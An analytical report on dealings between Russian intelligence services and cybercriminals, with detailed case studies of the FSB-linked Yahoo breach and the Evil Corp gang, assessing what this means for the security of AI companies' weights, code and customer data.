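# Russian intelligence services, cybercriminals and the risk to AI companies

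## How Russian intelligence services and cybercriminals deal with each other

Cybercriminals working from Russia have for years extorted money from foreign companies with little to fear from the police at home. The groups that attacked the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline, the meat processor JBS and the software company Kaseya in 2021 were all in Russia, according to *Dark Covenant* (2021), a study by Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about hackers. Russia's intelligence services also break into foreign networks, for secrets or for sabotage, and have long been in contact with cybercriminals. Some officers take bribes from them, some recruit them, and some have given them work. This contact matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because what a gang steals from them for ransom may interest a government for other reasons.

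It is hard to establish how close the contact is, because both sides hide it. In *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) caution that public evidence often shows criminals acting in line with the state's aims without showing that the state asked them to.

### The three services

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia broke up the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB's foreign espionage arm became the SVR (Foreign Intelligence Service). After several reorganisations, the FSB (Federal Security Service), now the largest of the agencies, took over most of the work inside the country. The GRU, the military intelligence directorate, was never part of the KGB. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025), a briefing for members of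 the US Congress, describes agencies with overlapping duties that compete for influence and access to the leadership.

All three services have hackers, who often appear in the literature under names given by security companies. The SVR's hackers, known as APT29 or Cozy Bear, try to break into networks unnoticed and stay there. The US government blames them for SolarWinds, a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. The GRU's two well-known units are 26165 (APT28 or Fancy Bear) and 74455 (Sandworm). American prosecutors charged members of Sandworm over NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017.

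The FSB matters most here because its duties include watching Russia's own criminal hackers, a job it shares with Department K of the Interior Ministry. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* (2022) summarises press accounts that the FSB also uses criminal hackers to fill out its cyber units. Two of the FSB's centres do most of its hacking. According to the UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023), Centre 16 intercepts and decrypts messages and breaks into foreign targets, while Centre 18, the Centre for Information Security, belongs to the counterintelligence service. The FSB officers in the Yahoo case were from Centre 18.

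Nobody commands all these hackers. *Unpacking Russia's cyber nesting doll* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that Russia tried to set up a central cyber command in the 2010s but never launched one. When APT28 and APT29 both broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016, it was unclear whether either knew about the other. So a stolen file that reaches one FSB officer may never reach the part of the state that could use it.

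### The criminal trades

Most serious break-ins are committed for money. Google's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Mandiant, the company's incident-response business, handled almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated hackers as by state-backed ones in 2024. The criminals specialise, and a single attack often involves several of their businesses.

An intrusion may begin with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, keys and session cookies from a computer. A session cookie proves that a user has logged in, so whoever steals one may get in without the password. The infostealer's operator sells the stolen data. An "initial access broker" then finds a way into a company's network, perhaps with one of those logins, and offers that access for sale on a criminal forum. Google's researchers found one buyer, linked to a ransomware group, who would pay 2–5% extra for access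 to hospitals.

The buyer may be an affiliate of a ransomware business. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment to unlock them. They now usually copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak site". The people who write the ransomware mostly leave the break-ins to affiliates and take a share of the ransom, an arrangement known as ransomware-as-a-service. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) counted at least 21 openly advertised affiliate programmes that started after May 2024. These programmes may require a newcomer to pay a deposit of, say, $5,000. They set minimum ransom demands of $50,000 or more and typically close the account of an affiliate who does nothing for a month. They also block attacks on Russia, other former Soviet states and the BRICS countries, which include China and India.

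Launderers then turn the proceeds, mostly cryptocurrency, into money that the gang can spend. The US government alleges that Sergei Ivanov ran three laundering services that handled more than a billion dollars.

Because this market is so finely divided, an intelligence service can buy malware or a login like any other customer, from a seller who neither knows nor asks who is paying.

### Toleration, protection and tasking

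Three words keep apart things that "state-linked hackers" runs together.

Toleration means the state knows of a criminal group but does not act against it. Hakmeh and colleagues put the ransomware operation LockBit in this category.

Protection means that officials actively shield criminals from arrest, extradition or investigation. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, said that when the Americans told their Russian counterparts about a wanted hacker, the hacker would vanish and later turn up working for the Russian government.

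Tasking means an intelligence officer asks or orders a criminal to break into a target or obtain particular information. The US Treasury alleged in 2019 that the FSB used the leader of the gang Evil Corp this way.

An officer who tolerates a hacker may also protect him or give him tasks. In the Yahoo case, the FBI accused Dmitry Dokuchaev, an FSB major, of conspiring to "protect, direct, facilitate, and pay criminal hackers". But an officer may tolerate a hacker without protecting him, and may do either without giving him tasks. Sherman, in *Russia's Vast Cyber Web Enables Deniability And Obscurity*, likewise distinguishes criminals who act at the state's direction from those who only have its protection.

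Recorded Future's studies sort the same relationships differently, into three types that the news media and other researchers often use. A direct association is a precise link between a state institution and a criminal. In an indirect affiliation, no such link is visible, but there are clear signs that the state uses a criminal's resources or people. In a tacit agreement, there is no link at all, but the targets or timing of the criminal activity suit the Kremlin, which ignores it.

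These categories mostly reflect how visible a link is, whereas toleration, protection and tasking describe what officials do. The case of Evgeniy Bogachev, who ran the GameOver Zeus botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control), illustrates the difference. Recorded Future classes his link to the state as "indirect" because it could not confirm that he worked for it. But it also judges that Russian law enforcement has at the very least protected him, and that he has lived openly in the Black Sea town of Anapa. Classified by what officials did, his case is one of protection.

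Recorded Future's category "tacit agreement" fits even less well. It includes state malware disguised as ransomware, such as NotPetya, although a state unit can build and release such malware without dealing with criminals. A gang that robs dentists in Ohio serves no identifiable Russian strategy, but the FSB still tolerates it if it knows about the gang and does nothing.

Sources disagree about how much Russian officials know about cybercriminal activity. Recorded Future argues that Russia's surveillance is so extensive that officials must see much of this activity and could shut it down. Sherman is more cautious, because Russia is large and has many hackers, and the belief that the Kremlin controls them all makes it look more powerful than it is. Both can be right, since the FSB very likely knows about LockBit but is very unlikely to follow every affiliate.

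### What each side gets

The main benefit for criminals is safety. Sherman describes an informal "social contract" under which they aim mainly at foreigners, stay out of the way of the Kremlin's foreign policy, and respond to officials' requests. In its 2025 study, Recorded Future judged it most likely that criminals also pay the security services for protection, and that the services call on them for data or attacks. This protection is unreliable, and a hacker who pays an officer can still end up in prison.

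Officials can also offer cybercriminals information. When American and Russian investigators still worked together, the Americans told the FSB about Bogachev's malware and the alias he used. Officials who received such requests learned which hackers the FBI was after and roughly what evidence it had. A warning from them could be very valuable to a hacker who travels abroad, where he might be arrested.

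Cybercriminals provide the state with skills it has trouble hiring. The Congressional Research Service says the intelligence services turn to outsiders partly because private companies and rival agencies compete for the same programmers. Sergei Mikhailov, then deputy head of the FSB's Centre 18, admitted to a Recorded Future source in the early 2010s that the FSB had too few technical experts. He also said it followed some criminal forums through confidential informants. This matters to AI companies because an informant might tell an officer that a gang has something unusual for sale.

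Recruitment can be friendly or coercive. In coercive cases, the authorities arrest a capable hacker and offer a choice between prosecution and paid work. In an early account, published by the Russian magazine *Hacker* in 2002, a hacker known as "UFO" was arrested for writing a program that harvested passwords. A man who called himself Sidorov and had links to the special services then met him in a Moscow restaurant and offered him well-paid work finding vulnerabilities, which he accepted.

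Criminals also give the intelligence services access and deniability. A gang may already be inside a network that a service wants to enter, or have the passwords to it, and buying that access costs less than breaking in from scratch. If the victim discovers the intrusion, it looks like ordinary theft.

The arrangement carries risks for Russia. The journalist Andrei Soldatov has pointed out that a state that outsources its hacking has to put up with hackers it can't control. Ruslan Stoyanov, a former Interior Ministry and Kaspersky Lab employee whom a Russian court convicted of treason in the same affair as Mikhailov and Dokuchaev, wrote that the worst outcome would be to let criminals steal abroad with impunity in exchange for intelligence. He warned that this would create a class of "patriotic thieves" who would sooner or later start robbing Russians. Stoyanov offered no proof that anyone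 had made such a deal, but he had worked close to the people who would have been tempted to.

### What an AI company could lose

An AI company holds several things that a thief could carry off, and they differ a good deal in who would want them.

- Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. With suitable software and hardware, a copy of them is enough to run the model, without the cost of training it.
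- Training methods and code include the recipes, experimental results and software with which the company builds its models. They could save a competitor expensive mistakes, though it takes skilled people to apply them.
- Training data ranges from public text to licensed collections and examples that the company paid experts to write.
- Customer conversations can contain medical questions, business plans, unpublished code and drafts by officials. An intelligence service could read them with no knowledge of AI at all.
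- Credentials and network access open the way to everything else. They may also lead into the systems of customers who have connected the company's products to their own files and email.

Criminals may not look for what a state would value most. Google's researchers found instructions from the ransomware group Conti listing the files members should look for as leverage: confidential documents, scans, personnel records, company projects and anything covered by European privacy law. A gang using such a list inside an AI company would look for customer data and internal documents. It might ignore the model weights, which are large and awkward to copy unnoticed, unless someone had told it what they were worth.

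### Five steps from a break-in to the Russian state

For a criminal intrusion to benefit the Russian state, five things have to happen:

1. Criminals break in.
2. They take something valuable.
3. The state learns of it.
4. The state obtains it.
5. The state can use it.

When a gang breaks into an AI company, Russian intelligence may still get nothing useful, because the process can fail at any step. The gang may find only marketing material, or it may steal source code and quietly sell it to a competitor before any intelligence officer hears of it. An officer who does hear of it may ask for a share of the ransom instead of the files. A service that obtains model weights still needs the chips and engineers to run the model.

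The steps can also happen in a different order. When an officer tasks a criminal, the third step comes first, because the officer knows about the break-in before it happens, and the fourth step is the purpose of the break-in. When the services only tolerate a criminal, the process goes no further than the second step. Any intelligence service can also get stolen data without a relationship with the gang that took it, by downloading the files the gang publishes on a leak site. Google warns that this data is as useful to a state as data from its own espionage.

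Each case, from Yahoo to the recent break-ins at AI companies, should be assessed by which of these steps the evidence shows. Proof of only the first two is evidence about a company's security, but not yet about the Russian government's involvement.

### What the evidence can bear

Five kinds of evidence carry most of what the public knows. They appear here roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

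| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | A defendant admits particular acts in court, at a cost to himself | It covers only what he admits. Officers he dealt with have admitted nothing |
| Indictment | American prosecutors have persuaded a grand jury that there is probable cause, and set out names, dates and acts | It is an accusation. If the accused stay in Russia, no trial tests it |
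| Sanctions notice | A government stands officially behind a claim, sometimes on the strength of secret intelligence | The evidence usually stays secret, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial |
| Leaked chat | What gang members told one another when they expected no outside reader | Whether it was true. Criminals boast and repeat rumours, and the officer's side is usually missing |
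| Vendor assessment | Patterns that a security company can observe, such as shared tools, timing and choice of targets | Whether anyone in the state gave an order |

News reports sometimes confuse these kinds of evidence. Fortune (2021) reported that, according to an indictment, Evil Corp's leader had worked for the FSB since 2017. Recorded Future instead attributes this statement to the Treasury's sanctions announcement, whose claims no prosecutor had to be ready to prove in court.

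The ranking is a rule of thumb. A leaked chat, for example, may show what a gang believed about its protectors better than any indictment. Vendors tend to know the limits of their method. Chatham House's *Mapping Russia's cyber proxy ecosystem* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Recorded Future attach confidence levels to their judgements and avoid asserting that a state commands a group unless the evidence is overwhelming. Recorded Future treats the arrests and prisoner exchanges in its 2025 study as indicators, not proof, although its headline conclusion that Russia now runs cybercrime as a "managed market" sounds much firmer.

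All five kinds share a limitation. Many intrusions never become public, and victims can often tell that files have left their networks but not where they went. The third and fourth steps take place inside Russia, between people with strong reasons to keep quiet, so a lack of public cases that reach those steps is less reassuring than it seems.

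## Yahoo: FSB officers use a wanted criminal inside an American technology company

Dealings between criminals and Russian intelligence officers did become public in the case of the break-in at Yahoo, then an email provider with more than a billion users. In February 2017 a federal grand jury in California charged two FSB officers and two hackers over the break-in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* has 47 counts and includes dates, payments and a cover note that one officer wrote to the other. Only one of the four men appeared before an American judge, so most of this unusually specific account remains an accusation.

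### A wanted man and his officers

U.S. grand juries indicted Alexsey Belan, a Latvian-born hacker known as "Magg", in 2012 and again in 2013 over break-ins at three American e-commerce companies. In June 2013 police in a European country arrested him at the request of the United States, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. The next month Interpol circulated a Red Notice asking its member states, including Russia, to arrest him. That November the FBI put him on its list of most wanted cybercriminals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*.

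Russia knew who Belan was and had a formal request to detain him, but prosecutors allege that two FSB officers put him to work instead.

Dmitry Dokuchaev, a major in the FSB's Centre 18, was his direct contact. Dokuchaev may have come to the service the same way. The Moscow Times' *Second FSB Agent Arrested for Treason Revealed as Notorious Hacker* relays an unverified source's claim that he stole from bank cards under the name "Forb" until the FSB threatened him with jail. Dokuchaev's superior, Igor Sushchin, was also head of information security at a Russian investment bank, where he monitored the staff's communications. The grand jury did not know whether the bank was aware that he worked for the FSB. A third officer, whom the indictment calls only "FSB Officer 3", was the senior FSB official at Centre 18.

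Mary McCord told reporters that Centre 18 was also the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on cybercrime (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Mary B. McCord Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*). An American investigator who wanted Russian help in catching Belan would therefore have had to ask the unit that was using him.

### Inside the network

The group got into Yahoo's network in early 2014, partly by using stolen employee logins. In September 2014 they scanned the corporate network and took information about its layout. Belan found two important things on the network.

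One was the user database. It held names, phone numbers, recovery email addresses, security questions with their answers, and a cryptographic value for each account, but no mail. The other was the account management tool, which Yahoo used to view and change those records, for instance when a user needed a new password.

By October 2014 Dokuchaev was looking up accounts in the management tool. In November and December Belan copied at least part of a backup of the database to a computer he controlled. Prosecutors put the number of accounts at more than 500 million. Belan also loaded a program onto Yahoo's network to remove traces of the intrusion from the company's logs. The indictment does not cover a separate breach in 2013, which affected over three billion accounts, according to CyberScoop.

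If these dates are right, an FSB officer was working inside Yahoo's systems about a month before Belan stole the database. That would mean Belan had given the officers access to take what they wanted themselves, rather than stealing a file and then looking for a buyer.

The two finds were more useful together. The management tool showed one account at a time and could not search the text of the records, but the stolen copy could be searched freely. Someone interested in a particular company could search the copy for every user whose recovery address was at that company, and who therefore probably worked there, and then open those accounts.

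The SEC (2018), the American markets regulator, found that Yahoo's security staff knew within days of the December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had taken what the staff called the company's "crown jewels". Senior managers and the legal department also learned of the theft, but Yahoo did not tell investors until 2016. The hackers kept their access until September 2016, about 21 months after the security staff discovered the theft. Yahoo, by then renamed Altaba, paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

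### Forged cookies

To read someone's mail, the group usually bypassed the login page by forging session cookies, a practice prosecutors call "minting". If a site accepts a forged cookie, it treats the user as already logged in. Intelligence services can also buy stolen cookies instead of forging them.

The hackers produced valid cookies in two ways. While inside Yahoo's network, they could run programs there that generated them. From outside, they needed a cryptographic value specific to each account, called a nonce, which was in the stolen database.

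Yahoo changed an account's nonce whenever its user changed the password. Forgeries made outside the network failed for users who had changed their passwords after Belan copied the database, but worked for those who had not, including some who had changed theirs just before the theft. This pattern gave investigators evidence that the forgers were using his copy, since it is hard to explain otherwise.

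The forgers also needed to know how Yahoo built its cookies, and the indictment accuses them of stealing the source code for this in August 2015. But Dokuchaev had forged a cookie as early as December 2014, and in July 2015 he sent Sushchin one with instructions for using it. Either the group had an earlier method or they had seen some of the code before the theft that prosecutors charged. They used forged cookies to read the contents of more than 6,500 accounts.

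### Whose mail the officers read

Many of the targets were people an intelligence service would want to watch, including Russian journalists and politicians critical of the government, diplomats, and American officials in cybersecurity, military and White House posts. Dokuchaev forged cookies to get into the account of an investigative reporter at the newspaper *Kommersant*.

An episode from December 2015 shows how information from the break-in reached an officer's report. The targets were a former economy minister of a country bordering Russia and his wife. On 18 December, FSB Officer 3 gave Sushchin information about a company the couple controlled. Three days later, Dokuchaev sent Sushchin a forged cookie for the wife's account, and Sushchin sent back a report on the couple the same day.

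Other targets are harder to explain. Sushchin worked at an investment bank and sent Dokuchaev a list of people connected with it. He named one employee as the "main target" and forwarded an email from that man's wife with the note that it "may be of some use". The officers later wrote a fake message from the Russian tax service to trick one of the bank's senior managers. Prosecutors did not say whether the officers were doing counterintelligence or using the FSB's tools for private business. But the senior officer took part in the former minister's case, so it is difficult to dismiss the whole operation as a sideline of two corrupt subordinates.

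The group also used Yahoo accounts as a route into other companies. On one day in February 2016, Dokuchaev opened the accounts of three officers of an American cloud storage company. Belan had earlier entered the mailbox of an officer at another American technology firm and searched it for the firm's name next to "password", and for "VPN", which lets staff into a company network from outside. Prosecutors said employees of online services made good targets because their mail could help the group break into more accounts.

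### A hundred dollars a mailbox

Access to Yahoo did not help with targets who used Google or a Russian email provider. To break into those accounts, Dokuchaev hired Karim Baratov, a young Canadian who advertised email hacking for a fee on Russian-language websites.

The conspirators combined their access to Yahoo with Baratov's hacking of other email accounts. On 9 October 2014 they used Yahoo's management tool to change the recovery address on the account of a metals executive in a country neighbouring Russia, and Dokuchaev then changed the password. The old recovery address was a Gmail account, and the next day Dokuchaev asked Baratov to break into it.

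Baratov sent the target an email that seemed to come from the mail provider, with a link to a fake login page that collected the password. He then sent his customer a screenshot as proof and handed over the password once the customer had paid him, generally about $100. Dokuchaev paid him $104.20 on 17 November 2015.

In all, Dokuchaev gave Baratov at least 80 accounts to attack, at least 50 of them at Google. The Daily Beast's *Russia-Connected Hacker Sentenced to 5 Years in US Prison* reports that only eight of the attempts succeeded, and that the prosecution and the defence agreed Baratov did not know he was working for the Russian government. Dokuchaev, an FSB major, used an alias, and Baratov thought he was just another customer.

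### What Belan got out of it

Belan, by contrast, knew whom he was dealing with. The indictment records payments to Baratov but none to Belan, who seems to have worked in exchange for his safety and whatever money he could make from his access to Yahoo.

The FSB failed to arrest Belan, and on 25 July 2016 FSB officer Dokuchaev also sent him information about the service's investigations and its methods for catching hackers, including recruiting informants against people whose servers were too well hidden to trace. Prosecutors said such information would have helped Belan avoid detection by American and other foreign police. It could equally have helped him avoid other Russian investigators.

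He made money in several ways:

- He altered servers behind Yahoo's search engine so that people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs ended up at an online pharmacy, which paid him a commission for the traffic.
- He searched mailboxes for credit card details and gift cards. He was still doing this in October 2016, after the group had lost its way into the network.
- He forged cookies in bulk, tens of thousands at a time, for more than 30 million accounts, so that spammers could have the users' contact lists.

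Measured by the number of accounts, the break-in was mostly a spam operation, and the group read mail through forged cookies in only a tiny share of the accounts. An intelligence service that wanted to read a few thousand mailboxes unnoticed would probably not have chosen to forge cookies for 30 million. The officers may have accepted the greater risk of detection in exchange for Belan's help, or they may have been unable to stop him. The spam operation is a good example of the loss of control that Soldatov warned about.

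### What the courts settled

Canadian police arrested Baratov in March 2017. He waived extradition and pleaded guilty that November to conspiracy to commit computer fraud and to eight counts of aggravated identity theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Hacker Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Pleads Guilty*, he admitted that he had agreed and tried to hack at least 80 accounts for one of the FSB officers, and that he had hacked more than 11,000 accounts for all his customers since 2010.

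BloombergQuint's *Russian Hackers' Helper in Yahoo Attack Gets 60 Months in Prison* (2018) reports that prosecutors wanted 94 months and the defence 45, and that the judge worried that headlines about Russians would count unfairly against a defendant who was not a ringleader. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2018) records a sentence of 60 months and a fine of $250,000. The court dismissed two further fraud charges at the government's request.

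Baratov's plea proves that he took the commissions and carried some of them out. It is weaker evidence about the FSB, because he had not known who his customer was and could only accept what prosecutors told him. He took no part in the break-in at Yahoo, and prosecutors did not charge him with stealing the company's trade secrets. Belan's intrusion, the officers' use of it and the help they gave him in return remain allegations. The three accused stayed in Russia and have not been tried.

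Some of it has support from elsewhere. Two weeks before the charges became public, Yahoo told investors in a filing that an intruder had accessed its proprietary code to learn how to forge cookies, as Fortune's *Yahoo Forged Cookies Used to Hack 32 Million Accounts* (2017) reported. The 32 million in the headline is close to the prosecutors' figure for Belan's spam scheme. Yahoo also linked some of this activity to a state-sponsored hacker, according to The Hill's *32M Yahoo accounts hacked in forged cookie attack*. The filing is good evidence that someone accessed the code, but weaker evidence of who did it, because a company that has lost its customers' data has reason to blame a foreign government.

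Russia imprisoned Dokuchaev, but for treason rather than the Yahoo hack. The authorities arrested him in December 2016, months before the Americans announced their charges. In April 2019 a Moscow military court sentenced him to six years and stripped him of his rank. His sentence was light because he had made a plea bargain and testified against his former boss, Sergei Mikhailov, who received 22 years, according to Meduza's *Last suspect in Russian treason case gets six years in prison* (2019). Russia's Supreme Court upheld Dokuchaev's conviction that July.

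The case file is secret. *Kommersant* reported that the defendants had passed material to the FBI from a Russian investigation of Pavel Vrublevsky, the founder of the payments company Chronopay. Interfax's *Russian Supreme Court upholds ex-FSB officer Dokuchayev's treason conviction* (2019) cites a source who suspected that they had dealt with the CIA and passed off their contacts with foreigners as recruitment attempts. Neither account mentions Yahoo, so the conviction is not evidence that Russia punished the hacking. It also neither confirms nor undermines the American charges, since Dokuchaev may have both spied on Americans, as the United States alleges, and helped them, as Russia convicted him of doing.

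### How far the precedent reaches

Prosecutors treated the operation as a theft of Yahoo's trade secrets as well as of personal data. Three of the counts allege economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The secrets were the user database, information about how the account management tool worked, and the source code for making cookies. Prosecutors also charged the same three thefts as ordinary trade secret theft, which does not have to involve a foreign government and carries a maximum of ten years per count instead of fifteen.

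Yahoo is the closest precedent for what might happen to an AI company. A criminal got into an American technology firm, and officers of a Russian intelligence service allegedly obtained its proprietary code through him and used it. Prosecutors allege all five steps from break-in to use, though they did not say whether the break-in was Belan's idea or the FSB's. An AI company also has user records, internal tools for managing accounts and confidential login code, like those the group took from Yahoo. An intruder who obtained them might be able to reach customers' conversations, the counterpart of Yahoo's mailboxes.

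The Yahoo case is a much weaker precedent for the theft of model weights and training methods. Dokuchaev and Sushchin wanted the cookie code because it gave them access to mailboxes. Russia had large webmail companies of its own, and nothing in the indictment suggests that anyone there meant to build a product from Yahoo's technology. *The Yahoo Indictment*, a post on the blog emptywheel, objected to the espionage counts on related grounds, arguing that American government hackers collect information in much the same way and that only Belan's profiteering set this case apart.

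The objection is legally debatable, because the counts depend on benefit to a foreign government and do not require that anyone copy a product. But it is useful because the label "economic espionage" can mislead. It suggests a state stealing technology to catch up with a competitor, while the officers in this case were reading other people's email, for which they needed a browser and a forged cookie. The Yahoo case offers almost no evidence on whether Russia could use an AI company's stolen code.

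## Evil Corp: a gang with state tasks and a protector

Unlike Alexsey Belan, who worked for the FSB as a lone fugitive, Evil Corp was a family business with premises in Moscow. The American and British governments allege that it also did jobs for Russian intelligence. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, married the daughter of a former senior FSB officer, and her father later shielded the gang from the Russian authorities. The two governments have published far less about the gang's intelligence work than prosecutors did about the Yahoo case, and more is publicly known about the protection than about that work.

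### From bank fraud to ransomware

*Evil Corp* (2024), a short history of the gang by Britain's National Crime Agency, produced with support from the FBI and the Australian police, dates Yakubets's start in cybercrime to about 2007. By 2009 he was working with Evgeniy Bogachev, who later ran GameOver Zeus. Their malware, Zeus, stole online banking passwords. Yakubets recruited and managed the people who moved the stolen money, according to a Treasury statement summarised in *Russian ‘Evil Corp’ Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged* (Rubenfeld, 2019). His father, Viktor, already had ties to money laundering. American prosecutors say the thieves tried to take about $220 million using Zeus and caused losses of about $70 million (*Assistant Attorney General Brian A. Benczkowski Delivers Remarks*).

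Police took down GameOver Zeus in 2014. That June Yakubets and several former associates launched their own malware, Dridex, and registered the address Ev17corp.biz to coordinate their work. The gang spread Dridex through phishing emails, used it to collect victims' bank logins, and transferred money out of their accounts. It also rented parts of its botnet to other criminals. By 2016 the gang had logins from customers of about 300 banks and financial institutions in more than 40 countries. The Treasury estimated that it took at least $100 million with Dridex, according to *Organization Excels at Niche Branding but Stumbles in Avoiding Enforcement* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Money Laundering News.

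In 2017 the gang began using Dridex infections to install ransomware called BitPaymer on the networks of large organisations. It could now collect ransoms through infections it had previously used for bank fraud, and the same access would also have been useful for espionage.

Prosecutors accuse Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's second in command, of carrying out BitPaymer attacks. He seems to have been learning as he went. According to FBI data cited in The Insider's *Organizer of hitmen from FSB's Vympel unit, along with six other Russians*, he searched the web that summer for information on bitcoin extortion and ways to delete backups. Leaked Russian bailiff records showed that he had run up debts on several small loans.

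The gang split in 2019. Igor Turashev, its administrator, went on to lead development of DoppelPaymer, a rival ransomware, while Yakubets and Ryzhenkov built WastedLocker. The National Crime Agency estimates that Evil Corp extorted at least $300 million in all. The agency does not explain whether that total includes the earlier bank thefts, so adding it to the figures for those thefts could count the same money twice.

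### Bank robbery in one document, espionage in another

On 5 December 2019 two American departments acted against the gang at once, and news reports have mixed up their claims ever since.

The Justice Department charged Yakubets and Turashev in Pittsburgh with conspiracy, computer hacking, wire fraud and bank fraud over Dridex, and charged Yakubets separately in Nebraska over Zeus. Benczkowski called each intrusion "effectively, a cyber-enabled bank robbery" and mentioned an order of Franciscan sisters among the victims. He did not mention the FSB. The victims in the Pittsburgh indictment include a firearms manufacturer and a company that works on thin-film deposition, a technology a foreign government might well want. But prosecutors accused the gang of taking money from its victims' accounts and did not accuse it of stealing their designs.

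The claim about the FSB came from the Treasury, which imposed sanctions on 17 people and seven entities that day. It alleged that Yakubets was working for the FSB as of 2017, and that the Russian state had given him projects including "acquiring confidential documents through cyber-enabled means". It also said that by April 2018 he was in the process of obtaining a licence from the FSB to work with classified information.

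The formal notice in the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official journal, is narrower. In it, the Treasury listed Yakubets partly for giving material support to the FSB. None of the other 16 people in the notice were listed on that ground. The Treasury listed Evil Corp itself for cybercrime that threatened American security or the economy, and the notice did not link the gang to the FSB.

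In 2024 the National Crime Agency went further, stating that before 2019 Russian intelligence services had tasked the group, not only its leader, with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. It also reported that Yakubets had been "developing or seeking to develop" relationships with officials of the FSB, the SVR and the GRU, which leaves open how many of these relationships he established. The UK Government's press release *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang* dropped that qualification, describing him as having ties to the FSB and the GRU, and did not mention the SVR.

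The British statement may not independently confirm the American one. The National Crime Agency supported the American action in 2019, and the FBI helped with the British paper, so both claims may rest partly on the same intelligence. The British agency describes its sources only in general terms, as police intelligence, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reporting from private companies and open sources.

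No target of this work has become public, nor has any document that the gang stole for the state, so outsiders cannot tell whether Yakubets delivered anything, let alone anything useful. The governments have alleged that the state gave the order, which is one of the five steps from a break-in to use by the state, but they have not shown that it received or used anything.

They have also not explained how the tasks worked. The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*, a news profile, describes Yakubets using his access to victims' computers to get documents for the FSB. The Treasury's phrase is vaguer and could also cover new break-ins at targets that an officer had chosen. The difference matters to an AI company because, if officers search computers that a gang has already infected, any infected laptop could expose the company, even if no officer had thought of targeting it. Dridex had infected so many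 computers that searching them would have been an obvious thing to do, but nobody has published evidence that officers did it.

The Record places the FSB allegation in the indictment, as do Fortune and *Operation Cronos continues*, an analysis by the security company Sophos. RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions, Indicts Hackers With Alleged Russian Intelligence Ties* attributes the Treasury's words to the Justice Department, but Money Laundering News keeps the two departments' claims separate.

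Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, said in 2019 that there was no proof of the American allegations. Court cases give some support to the fraud allegations, but no comparable evidence supports the claims about espionage. Andrey Ghinkul, a Moldovan who administered the malware, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and British courts have sentenced eight of Yakubets's money launderers to a combined total of more than 40 years in prison.

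In October 2024, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Ryzhenkov in Texas. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Series of Ransomware Attacks*, he and others broke into American companies from June 2017, encrypted their files with BitPaymer and demanded millions of dollars. These charges, too, concern extortion, not work for the state. American officials believe Ryzhenkov is in Russia, and no court has tested the case against him.

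### The father-in-law

Eduard Benderskiy served in Vympel, a special forces unit that belonged to the KGB and later to the FSB. He then built a large private security business, and in 2016 and 2017 his companies had the exclusive right to guard Russian oil facilities in Iraq. Around that time, his daughter Alena began travelling with Yakubets and other members of Evil Corp. She married Yakubets in 2017 at a wedding that cost more than £250,000.

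Benderskiy apparently kept his connections with the state after his official career ended. The investigative outlets Bellingcat and The Insider linked him to the murder of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a former Chechen commander, in a Berlin park in August 2019. The Insider reported that the gunman, Vadim Krasikov, had been in regular contact with Benderskiy before the killing. Krasikov returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

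Before the sanctions, Benderskiy mainly made introductions. According to the National Crime Agency, he used his status and contacts to help the gang build relationships with intelligence officials, while Yakubets handled the dealings with them. This is consistent with the Treasury's statement that Yakubets was working for the FSB in 2017, the year of the wedding. But by then he had been stealing from foreign bank accounts for about eight years. The authorities probably tolerated him before the marriage, which helped turn that toleration into a closer relationship.

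The National Crime Agency reports that several other members of the gang had their own ties to the state, so some of the gang's connections may not have depended on Benderskiy. In December 2022, three years after the split, Turashev and his company came third in a programming contest organised by Wagner, the Russian mercenary group.

Benderskiy's role changed after December 2019, when the United States named the gang's leaders and offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Yakubets. According to the National Crime Agency, Benderskiy then provided senior members with security and made sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them. The British government cited "political and physical protection" in its reasons for sanctioning him, reproduced by the Government of Jersey (2024).

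Yakubets's father-in-law was probably more useful to him against threats inside Russia than against extradition. The Russian constitution already forbids the extradition of citizens, and The Record notes that the FSB formally has no power to investigate crimes committed abroad. But a policeman or a rival official might have wanted to arrest a rich and notorious hacker, or extort money from him, and a relative with influence in the security services could discourage both.

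Yakubets also had a job at the National Engineering Corporation. Igor Chaika, whose father sits on Russia's Security Council, was a major investor in the company. American investigators believed that this job, like the family connection, helped the gang avoid police attention. Yakubets himself seems to have made little effort to avoid it. He drove a Lamborghini with a number plate that spelled "thief", and a photograph published by the National Crime Agency shows him talking to a Russian policeman in front of the car.

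Evil Corp thus fits two of the three categories at different times. The alleged tasking took place before 2019, and the best-described protection came later. Sophos notes that the state work the police identified seems to predate the 2019 charges, and judges that the 2024 disclosures do not definitively establish any tasking. This judgment is fair on the published evidence, though two governments have now backed the claim of tasking.

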